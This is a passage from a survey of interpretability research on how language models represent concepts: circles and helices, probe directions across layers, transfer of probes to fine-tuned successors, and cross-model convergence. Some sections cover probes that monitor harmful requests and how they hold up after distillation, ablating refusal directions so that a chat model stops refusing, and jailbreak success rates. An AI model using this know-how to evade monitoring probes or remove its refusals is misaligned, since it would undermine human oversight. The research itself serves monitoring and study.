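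Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model represents the days of the week as seven separate states arranged in a circle. The days are discrete, so the result may not extend to continuous concepts such as colour. Each day's name is also a separate token, which explains some but not all of the stepwise pattern.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiment on web text, the preceding text shifted the activations for all seven days together, so the days' positions relative to one another were more stable than the position of any one day. This matters for any probe with a fixed cut-off. Activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were 0.90 apart. Most of this scatter came from the shared shift, and after the researchers subtracted it, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the days formed separate clusters.

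### Numbers on a helix

Numbers have a size, which suggests a line, but they also have digits that repeat. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found both patterns in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They model the activation of a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where C is a matrix fitted to the activations. The first entry is a straight line for size, and each value of T adds a circle that repeats every T numbers. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, so they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

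Circles are useful for addition because angles add. On the circle with T = 10, the number 27 is at 7/10 of a full turn and 35 is at 5/10. Together they make 12/10 of a turn, which is the same position as 2/10 and matches the last digit of their sum, 62. Kantamneni and Tegmark found attention heads in GPT-J that move the two numbers' helices to the last token, and MLP layers that combine them into the helix of the sum.

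To test whether the model uses this structure, they gave GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed, then replaced that number's activation with the fitted helix's value for the original number. This raised the original answer's score by up to 7.2. Substituting the original number's real activation raised it by up to 8.3, the same number of principal components by 6.1, and a polynomial fit by 3.1. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplying by 1.5 (5.2 against 6.7), so it probably misses something that the model uses for other tasks.

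A linear probe for size can read the straight part of the helix, and a linear probe for even and odd numbers can read the circle with T = 2, which alternates between 1 and −1. Both probes may score very well, but neither would reveal the rest of the helix. A size axis may also fail outside the range of its training examples. In GPT-J, the first principal component is roughly linear from 0 to 99 but jumps at 100.

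Models may use the helix even for concepts that have their own circle. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that LLaMA-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. This is compatible with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, because moving a point on the circle can change the model's starting month however it does the sum.

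### Where the curves come from

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles to how often months appear together in text, which depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies therefore looks the same if we move every month forward by one. The principal components of such a table are waves that complete a whole number of cycles per year. If neighbouring months appear together most often, the strongest waves after the constant one are a cosine and a sine with one cycle per year, and plotting one against the other gives a circle. Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve.

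Karkada and colleagues prove this for word embeddings, and their predictions also match the representations in large language models. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that names two months, presumably because months also share seasonal words such as "snow". *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries and derives, for example, the circle of fifths from the way chords occur together in music. A circle can arise from the statistics of the training data alone, so finding one is not evidence that the model calculates with it.

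Curves also complicate the search for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, show that an SAE can represent a curve with a small group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. In the second case, a researcher who examines features one at a time might find one for Monday and another for Tuesday without noticing that they lie on a circle. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) proposes a supervised alternative that, unlike the circular probe, doesn't require the researcher to guess the shape first. It learns a linear map from the activations to the subspace that contains the curve, and the position in that subspace of each value of the concept.

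### Relations between two things

Some information is in the difference between two activations rather than in the position of either one. For example, after "The ball is left of the plane", a model has to represent which object is on the left. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) reads such relations from the difference between two tokens' activations. The probe maps the activations to a smaller space with a linear transformation. In that space, the distance between "ball" and "plane" indicates whether the two are directly related, and the direction from one to the other indicates the type of relation, with one learned direction for "left of" and another for "above".

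The probe was tested on descriptions of spatial layouts, family trees, metro maps, social interactions and the order of variables. In the middle layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances reached about 0.80, and the correlation for relation type reached 0.50 to 0.70. Both were close to zero with random weights, so the structure comes from training. Both scores fell as the descriptions included more objects. For social interactions and metro maps, adding two objects cut the score for relation type by more than half.

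## Does an axis survive in other layers and after further training?

Researchers who find an axis at layer 14 of a base model may want to reuse it at layer 25, or at layer 14 of a chat model trained from that base. In both cases, the activations have the same width and related coordinates, so they can apply the old probe unchanged and measure the angle between the old direction and one computed from the new activations.

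Only the old probe's score on the new activations shows whether it can be reused, and many papers don't report that score. A newly trained probe shows only whether the information is still there. The angle between the old and new directions isn't enough either, because an old probe can keep working even when that angle is large.

### Where a property becomes readable

Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, ran abstracts from six scientific fields through 11 models with 124 million to 24 billion parameters. At each layer, they fitted a plane to separate the last-token activations of one field from those of another. Average accuracy across the 15 pairs of fields rose towards the final layers, where most pairs were perfectly separable, though computer science and electrical engineering usually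 were not. Most of the other pairs remained separable when the researchers masked the rarer words, up to a threshold of 50% to 60%, so the separation didn't depend on a few technical terms.

Larger models separated the fields better, but they also have wider activations, which make a separating plane easier to find whatever the activations represent. Width can't explain why separation improves with depth, since every layer of a model has the same width. Saglam and colleagues suggest that it improves because the model computes its output from the last layer with a linear map, the unembedding.

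Accuracy didn't always rise steadily. In Gemma 2, it went up and down from layer to layer, perhaps because the layers alternate between attending to nearby tokens and attending to the whole text. Mistral models showed a similar zigzag, which the researchers attribute to attention heads sharing some of their computations. This explanation is less convincing, because LLaMA-3.1's attention heads also share computations, and the researchers don't report a zigzag for that model.

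The identity of the current token follows a different pattern across layers. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, found that linear probes could identify the token most easily in the earliest layers and least easily around the middle. It then became easier to identify again, before becoming harder near the output. Scores on sentence classification, retrieval and similarity also dipped in the middle, so meaning didn't simply replace token identity there. These scores were usually highest in the last few layers, though not always in the very last.

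Rizwan and colleagues also compared each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used nearly the same words but had a different meaning. In every layer, some sentences were closer to the one with similar wording than to the paraphrase, though this was less common in late layers. Poorly matched examples can therefore make an axis partly reflect wording rather than meaning at any layer.

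Despite the dip, the middle layers can still be a good place to look for some axes. Gilg and colleagues trained preference probes at 20 depths of Gemma-3-27B. The probes' correlation with the model's measured preferences was about 0.6 at layer 2 and was highest between layers 26 and 35, around the middle of the model.

### How far a direction turns between layers

A direction turns when later layers add to the difference between two classes. Suppose that at layer 10 the mean difference is (2, 0) and the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate. A probe along (1, 0) then has a d′ of 2 and an AUROC of 0.92. If the next ten layers add (0, 3) to the difference, it becomes (2, 3), which is 56 degrees from the old direction. The old probe works as well as before, because the difference of 2 along the first coordinate is unchanged.

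The probe gets worse if later layers also write unrelated information along that coordinate. If they raise the standard deviation to 2, d′ falls to 1 and the AUROC falls to 0.76. If they instead add the same amount to every activation, the AUROC doesn't change, but the probe's cut-off is off by that amount.

In real models, a concept's direction turns by large angles across layers. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, computed mean-difference directions for 17 concepts, such as sentiment, negation and urgency, at every layer of 29 base models. Henry divided each model's layers into segments, each centred on a layer where the two classes were especially far apart. The directions at the first and last layers of a segment had an average cosine of only 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The sharpest turn between two neighbouring layers averaged about 52 degrees.

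Sampling error can't explain much of this. When Henry split the examples in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer, the cosine between the two was about 0.97 in seven of the eight models checked. That check used the layers with the clearest separation, so the error at the start of a segment is probably larger. The figure of 0.285 also depends on where the segments begin and end, since directions turned further in longer segments.

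Henry found no clear evidence that a concept has a special layer where its direction settles. In 69% of the 493 combinations of model and concept, removing the direction just after a segment ended reduced the final separation between the classes more than removing it at the segment's peak. But compared with removal at other layers of similar depth, removal just after the segment had the larger effect only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. The larger effect in the first comparison came from removing the direction later, which leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild it.

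Steering vectors for risk-taking also changed quickly from layer to layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) reports that, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, most vectors had a cosine of about 0.5 with their counterparts two layers away. Eight layers away, the cosine was close to that of random vectors. One type of vector, computed by averaging activations over the model's own replies, still had a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with its counterparts 14 to 16 layers away. Most of the others came from the last token of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens may remove features specific to one position, though the experiment didn't isolate this cause.

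Angles don't show whether a probe from one layer works at another, but Gilg and colleagues tested this directly. They applied the preference probe from each of the 20 layers to the activations of every other. Probes from layer 26 onwards worked almost as well on one another's layers as on their own. Their cosines were at least 0.5, and at least 0.8 for neighbouring layers in the sample. Probes from layers 2 to 17 were almost at right angles to the late ones and transferred poorly to late layers. (When Sadeghi and Becker compared ten depths, they computed new directions at each, so their results don't address this.)

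Gilg and colleagues conclude that preference has a single axis through most of the network. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, so a more accurate description is that the late directions differ but give similar scores. Steering had most of its effect between layers 17 and 26 and almost none after layer 35, where reading preference from the activations still worked well.

### Picking the best layer

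Many studies report only the layer where the probe scored highest, and part of that score may be luck. If a probe contains no information about the concept and is tested on 50 positive and 50 negative examples, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.058. If such probes gave independent scores across 32 layers, the highest would average 0.62. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the real inflation is smaller. If the 32 layers were equivalent to five independent ones, the highest score would average 0.57.

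Gilg and colleagues avoided this inflation by choosing the layer on separate examples. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, chose the best layer on the same evaluation set they used to report its correlation, so their correlations are probably somewhat too high.

The choice of layer can also distort the results of a transfer study. Researchers who report only the layer where the old probe works best on the new model may hide a loss at most other layers. If they instead pick the layer with the best test score on the old model, that score may be high partly by luck, so the probe can seem to get worse on the new model when nothing has changed. Reporting the change at every layer avoids both problems.

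Henry objects that the best layer for a probe may be the one where the example sentences differ most in surface features. Choosing the layer on separate examples doesn't help if those examples have the same surface differences.

### From a base model to its successors

Developers often replace a model with another trained from the same base, and people who monitor the model would like to keep using the same probe. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether probes for harmful requests still work after such a change. The study used four base models and two successors of each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

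The prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that use the same alarming words. For example, it pairs a safe request about how to kill a Python process with an unsafe one about how to kill a person. Tsatsos averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens, standardised every coordinate and trained a logistic regression on the base model. Tsatsos then applied the same probe, with the base model's standardisation, to the successor's activations at the same layer.

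Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups, such as historical events and words with two meanings, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training. Tsatsos chose the layer using only the seven training groups. To measure rotation, Tsatsos computed the "safety direction" in both models, which is the mean difference in activations between unsafe and safe prompts.

| Base model | AUROC on base | Change on distilled model | Rotation | Change on chat model | Rotation |
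|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 | 35° | −0.006 | 34° |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 | 35° | +0.017 | 24° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 | 31° | +0.027 | 17° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 | 31° | +0.006 | 17° |

The safety direction rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. The changes were similar with one fixed layer per model (−0.019 to +0.027), so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of layer. A simpler mean-difference probe lost at most 0.030 AUROC at any layer of any successor model.

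Small losses remain possible because the 95% intervals for the distilled models extend down to −0.045. These intervals are also somewhat too narrow, since the eight tests share most of their training prompts. Tsatsos gave the chat models plain text without their usual formatting, so the probes might behave differently in ordinary use.

### Why so little is lost

If the safe and unsafe activations form two round clouds of equal spread, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction has its separation d′ multiplied by cos θ. The cosine falls slowly at first, so at 30 degrees the probe still keeps 87% of the separation. When the AUROC is already high, it falls even less than d′ does. In the distilled LLaMA, for example, a newly trained probe has an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a d′ of 2.09. Turning it by 35 degrees would reduce d′ to 1.71 and the AUROC to 0.886. The old probe's actual AUROC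 was 0.897.

In the four distilled models, the old probes kept 0.88 to 0.98 of the separation that a new probe achieves, more than the 0.82 to 0.86 that rotation alone would have left. Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, where it doesn't affect the probe's output. Lee and Kondor make the same point in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026).

Suppose the difference between the classes turns by 35 degrees, from (2, 0) to (2, 1.4), while the old probe points along (1, 0). The old probe's scores for the two classes are as far apart as before, but a new probe could also use the second coordinate. If both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, the new probe has a d′ of 2.44 and the old one keeps 0.82 of that, as cos 35° predicts. If the second coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 instead, it adds less, so the new probe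 has a d′ of only 2.12 and the old one keeps 0.94 of that. The old probe can therefore keep more of the d′ than the cosine predicts if the successor's difference turns towards a direction in which activations also vary a lot within each class.

The evidence for this excess is weak because it comes from four models with wide intervals. In the chat models, the old probes kept more than the angle predicted in two cases and less in the other two.

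The old probes also did well because the successors made the two classes easier to separate. In all eight cases, a new probe trained on the successor scored higher than the base model's probe did on the base model, by 0.003 to 0.052. The transferred probes scored 0.006 to 0.033 lower than these new probes. Reusing a probe is therefore slightly less accurate than training a new one, even if the old probe's score hasn't fallen.

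Distillation rotated the safety direction and directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos built 38 of these unrelated directions as controls, using labels such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. The direction for prompt length rotated further than the safety direction in every model.

These angles also depend on how researchers scale the coordinates. Tsatsos divided both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations before comparing them. Without this step, the cosine for Qwen2.5-Math-7B ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were in the training set, because a few coordinates have very large values. Cosines from papers that don't rescale the activations may be unstable for the same reason.

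### Words, false alarms and cut-offs

A probe that transfers may still detect only alarming words, so Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the prompts' text alone. The best one, which used short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728 on XSTest. The base models' probes scored 0.15 to 0.20 higher, so they detected something beyond those words.

The probes' advantage was smaller on prompts from OR-Bench, which contains 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes, trained only on XSTest, scored between 0.669 and 0.840, while the text classifier scored 0.640. For LLaMA, the difference was only 0.03. Applying the probes to the successor models again changed the scores little, by −0.015 to +0.053, but for some models accuracy was lower to begin with and had less room to fall.

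At their default cut-off, the base models' probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. This suggests that the probes respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds, like the probes Wang and colleagues tested.

On the distilled models, the same probes at the same cut-off flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts. The probes still ranked the prompts about as well as before, so the scores must have shifted relative to the cut-off. If the shift is uniform, a new cut-off would correct it without retraining the probe. The cut-off didn't carry over between datasets either. A cut-off that flagged 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts in the base models flagged only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts.

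### Facts and truth after instruction tuning

Other properties survive instruction tuning, though not always. Shrivastava and Holtzman studied questions that chat models usually refuse to answer, such as the average rate of substance abuse in an occupation. Base models answer them, so the researchers trained probes to predict a base model's answers from its activations on harmless sentences, such as "This document describes" followed by the occupation. They then applied the probes to the chat version's activations and compared the predictions with the answers the chat model gave after a jailbreak.

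The researchers tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and a 6-billion-parameter Yi model. For many questions, a probe trained on the base model did about as well on the chat model as one trained on the chat model itself. Transfer was weaker for political figures and invented names. In many of the cases where the base model's probe failed, the chat model's own probe also did badly, so the failure isn't evidence that tuning moved the information. The researchers measured success by correlation, which, like AUROC, is unaffected by a uniform shift in the scores.

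Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, made a similar comparison for truth in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They computed the difference between mean activations on true and false statements in the base model, in a version fine-tuned on example replies, and in Meta's chat model. On six datasets, using the base model's direction in place of a later model's own changed accuracy by between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. The base model's direction could also steer the later models. On a scale where 1 means a complete switch between "true" and "false", its effect differed from that of each model's own direction by at most 0.04.

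### Reinforcement learning

The evidence on reinforcement learning is thinner and mixed. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same four base models by reinforcement learning alone. The safety direction had a cosine of at least 0.999 with the original direction, and the probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether a probe survives change.

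Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, found a much larger change in the small model Qwen3-0.6B. The axis separated prompts that call for reasoning, mostly mathematics problems, from factual questions. Nabi compared the model with a public checkpoint trained by GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Averaged over layers, the cosine between the directions before and after training was 0.453 for mean differences and 0.445 for probes. The directions were similar in the earliest layers and least similar around layer 15 of 28, where the cosine was as low as 0.17.

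New probes trained on the checkpoint still had an AUROC of 1.00, so the information had survived. But Nabi didn't apply the original probe to the new model, so we don't know whether the old axis would still have worked. It might have, despite a turn of 63 degrees, because the classes were so far apart.

A text-only classifier could also detect the property easily, with an AUROC of 0.991 even after Nabi matched the prompts for length. Without control directions, we can't tell whether this axis turned more than any other. The activations as a whole changed a great deal, with an average cosine of 0.49 between the two activations for the same prompt at the last layer. Nabi didn't train the checkpoint, so it isn't clear which part of its training caused the change.

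### When training changes how the model refuses

Refusal is the clearest case of an axis that doesn't survive further training. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts in each of their models. They tried every token position and layer and kept the direction that changed refusals most. The base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with its successors' directions.

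The base model's refusal direction also failed to steer Meta's chat model, which refused 98% of harmful prompts. Removing the chat model's own refusal direction reduced this to 1%, but removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding the chat model's own direction made it refuse all harmless prompts, whereas adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. In the version fine-tuned on example replies, however, adding the base model's direction led to refusals of 85% of harmless prompts.

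This result seems to conflict with Tsatsos's, possibly because Tsatsos measured whether a probe could recognise harmful requests, while Du and colleagues chose directions for their effect on the model's replies. Both studies subtract the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones. But a base model can represent that a request is harmful without having learned to refuse it, and Du and colleagues' base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts. Their search may also have chosen different tokens or layers in different models, which could lower the cosine even if training had not changed the directions.

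How developers train a model to refuse also matters. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three copies of each of the base versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned one copy on example replies and another on replies that first reason about whether the request is safe. They trained the third with ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse replies.

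In all three models, each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. The directions from ORPO and from plain example replies were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning. In Gemma's later layers, the cosine between these two was 0.8 to 0.72, an angle of 37 to 44 degrees. That is only slightly more than the rotations after which Tsatsos's probes still worked, so these angles alone don't show that a probe would fail.

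Nguyen and colleagues also found changes in which parts of the model produce refusals. They swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts, one component at a time, to see which component had the largest effect. In LLaMA, this was an attention head in layer 30 after training on example replies, and the MLP in layer 31 after training with reasoning. After ORPO, the effect was spread over several MLPs.

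The copies also behaved differently. In one set of jailbreak tests, attacks on LLaMA succeeded 34% of the time after training on example replies, 7% after training with reasoning and 1% after ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the internal differences to the training method because they kept the base models and settings the same. But ORPO requires pairs of replies, so they trained the ORPO copies on a different set of about 11,000 prompts, without the 16,000 harmless instructions they used for the other two methods. Some of ORPO's distinctive effects may therefore come from its data.

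## Do separately trained models arrange concepts alike?

The cosine between axes from two separately trained models is undefined when their activations have different lengths, as with Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 entries) and Qwen2.5-7B (3,584). Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have activations of the same length, but the cosine is still uninformative because the two models' coordinates are unrelated.

### The same arrangement in different coordinates

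Suppose model A represents "The soup was good" as (5, 0), "The soup was fine" as (5, 5) and "The soup was awful" as (0, 5). Model B has the same arrangement rotated by 53 degrees, which gives (3, 4), (−1, 7) and (−4, 3). Every coordinate is different, but in both models "good" is 5 from "fine" and 7.07 from "awful".

The bad-to-good direction, "good" minus "awful", is (5, −5) in A and (7, 1) in B. The cosine between them is 0.6, which reflects only the rotation. A 90-degree rotation would have made it 0. But scoring the sentences along each model's own axis, scaled to length 1, gives 3.5, 0 and −3.5 in both models.

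We can therefore compare models by how their activations for the same inputs relate to each other. This works for any mean difference Δμ, because the dot product of an activation h with Δμ is the average dot product of h with the positive examples minus its average dot product with the negative ones. If two models have the same dot products between activations for every pair of inputs, their mean differences rank the inputs identically, even if the models use different coordinates.

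### Measuring similarity

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole tables of dot products. It subtracts each model's average activation, computes the dot product for every pair of inputs, and takes the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long vector. With n inputs, both tables are n by n, so the models can have different widths. If the rows of X and Y are the centered activations of the two models,

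CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating either model's activations, or multiplying all of them by the same number, doesn't change the result.

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the fraction of an input's k closest inputs that are the same in both models. If the two models' lists of ten share three inputs, the overlap is 0.3. The score does not depend on how far away those neighbours are.

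Neither measure shows whether two models share a particular axis. Take four reviews: a positive and a negative one of a restaurant, and a positive and a negative one of a film. In model A, topic is ±1 on the first coordinate and sentiment is ±2 on the second. In model B, topic is ±2 and sentiment is ±1 on the same coordinates. Each review's nearest neighbor has the same sentiment in A but the same topic in B, so the overlap for k = 1 is 0, and CKA is only 0.47. Yet in both models, the second coordinate perfectly separates positive from negative reviews.

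Two models can also score as almost identical when only one of them has a sentiment direction. Suppose the first coordinate is topic, at ±10 in both models, and the second coordinate in A is sentiment, at ±1. In B, the second coordinate is 1 for the positive restaurant review and the negative film review, and −1 for the other two. CKA is then 0.9999 and the overlap is 1, although no direction in B separates positive from negative reviews, because whatever varies most dominates both measures. Similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour either. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that 14 models agreed in their representations but disagreed in their reasoning.

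### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one representation, a statistical model of the reality behind the data. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar nearest neighbours for the same images. The researchers also gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models.

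They suggest several causes. Fewer representations are good for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and deep networks tend towards simple solutions. They also give a mathematical argument about models that learn to tell whether two observations occur close together. Under some conditions, the best such model satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + c,

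where f(a) is the vector for observation a and c is a constant. Suppose "snow" appears in 1% of passages but in 8% of those that contain "ski". The logarithm is then log 8, or about 2.1. If snow and skis appear together equally often in photographs, an image model should learn the same dot product. The constant cancels in a mean difference, so the two models would also order inputs in the same way along their axes.

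The proof requires each kind of observation to preserve all the information about the event, which captions and photographs don't do. In the experiments, the overlap between language and vision models reached 0.16, well above the chance level of 0.01 but far below 1. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to.

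### Chance, layers and scale

Part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA is above zero even for unrelated representations, and higher for wider models. On 1,024 randomly paired inputs, CKA averages about 0.10 if both models effectively use 100 dimensions and about 0.29 if both use 300. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models, which have more pairs, can score higher by chance.

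To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the whole search over layers, and set the zero point near the top of the resulting scores. The correction lowered the correlation between language models' performance and their CKA with vision models from 0.86 to 0.45. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) cites this work in arguing that the reported alignment may partly be spurious correlation. That objection is weaker for neighbour overlap, because its correlation with performance held after the correction.

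Other researchers dispute how local the agreement is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. More capable models shared more of these links, but the trend flattened when the lengths also had to match. The researchers take the overlap in links as evidence of shared global structure. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbour, so comparing trees mostly repeats the local comparison of nearest neighbours.

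Shi and colleagues also question the correction for CKA. Its zero point can depend on the layer that uses the most dimensions, even if another layer gives the best match. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a rising trend with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When they fixed the layer in advance, either at mid-depth or at the end, the correction did not change the trend's sign. It is therefore still unclear whether the global arrangement converges.

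The measured overlap also depends on the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set of images and captions from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Some decline is expected, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer in a larger set, and agreeing on them takes finer distinctions. But pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 on the larger sets. The overlap between images and text was stable when the nearest 1% of inputs were counted instead, so vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

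### Language models compared with one another

Text and images contain different information, so disagreement between text and image representations is weak evidence of how much two language models would disagree about the same text. Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models on descriptions of images from the same category. The distances between descriptions correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 across model families.

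Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, found much less agreement among 16 language models, from GPT-2 to recent Llama and Qwen models. For sentences from the web, the models' distances between sentences correlated at about 0.53, but only at about 0.10 among the nearest 0.5% of neighbours. The method probably exaggerates this drop. Distances between close neighbours vary little, so a small disagreement lowers the correlation more, and a simulation with unrelated neighbourhoods gave −0.16 instead of 0. Weak agreement on close neighbours would still matter for semantic axes, because researchers often compute them from pairs of nearly identical sentences.

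Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared directions instead of sentences. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They used CKA to compare the angles between these directions in 23 models from five families. Their version of CKA averages zero for unrelated models, and they compared layers at fixed relative depths. Together, these choices avoid both problems Gröger and colleagues identified.

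Average CKA between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 for shuffled words. The unembedding vectors alone gave 0.64, so much of the agreement is already present in how the models score output words. Within families, agreement rose with size only up to about a billion parameters, and Gemma-3 was an outlier. These results concern directions for single words, averaged over many contexts, so they don't show that the models agree equally well on properties of whole sentences.

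A small exploratory study of six models with 1 to 3 billion parameters found much weaker agreement on 10,000 passages of ordinary text. The best-matching layers of models from different families had a CKA of only about 0.2, also corrected for chance, while two sizes of Llama reached 0.91. The similarity between families was too high to be chance, but it had little practical use. Probes transferred through a linear map between a Gemma and a Qwen model recognised sports articles with 71% accuracy and toxic text with 64%, and were near chance on sentiment. Between the two Llama models, accuracy on sports articles reached 97%. These results may understate what the models share, because the study tested transfer for only one pair from different families, and a map fitted to the news articles themselves did worse on them (50%) than one fitted to general text.

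### Anchor prompts as shared coordinates

CKA gives one number for a pair of models, but it doesn't provide shared coordinates for describing an axis in both. One solution, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2022 as relative representations, is to describe each activation by its cosine similarities to those of a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If "good" and "fine" are the anchors in the soup example, the bad-to-good direction has cosines of 0.71 and 0 with them in both models. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the method's premise as internal geometry that stays consistent while absolute coordinates differ. According to Huh and colleagues, the method allowed an encoder trained on one language to work with a decoder trained on another, without a trained connection between them.

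Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, applied this idea to semantic axes in chat models from five families: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B. Their anchors were 300 prompts, 20 from each of 15 benchmarks. For each model, they recorded the last token's activation for every anchor at one layer, subtracted the average, and scaled each result to length 1. These vectors form the rows of a matrix Â. A direction v of length 1 then has the anchor coordinates

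u = Âv,

a list of 300 cosines, whatever the model's width.

Ten axes were computed in each model, each as the difference between mean activations on 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. For the same axis in two models, the cosine between anchor coordinates averaged 0.79 among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and these four.

To test detection, they trained a logistic regression for each axis on the anchor coordinates of prompts in four of the models, then applied it to new prompts in the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The table gives the average cosines and AUROCs. For the first four axes, the positive and negative examples come from different benchmarks.

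| Axis | Cosine among the four | Cosine with Gemma | AUROC, the four | AUROC, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Refusal (harmful or harmless request) | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
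| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Racial bias | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.65 |

The average AUROC across all ten axes was 0.95 for the four similar models and 0.74 for Gemma. A second classifier predicted which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to, with an accuracy of 0.83 for the four similar models and 0.16 for Gemma. Guessing would give 0.10.

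### The concept or the dataset?

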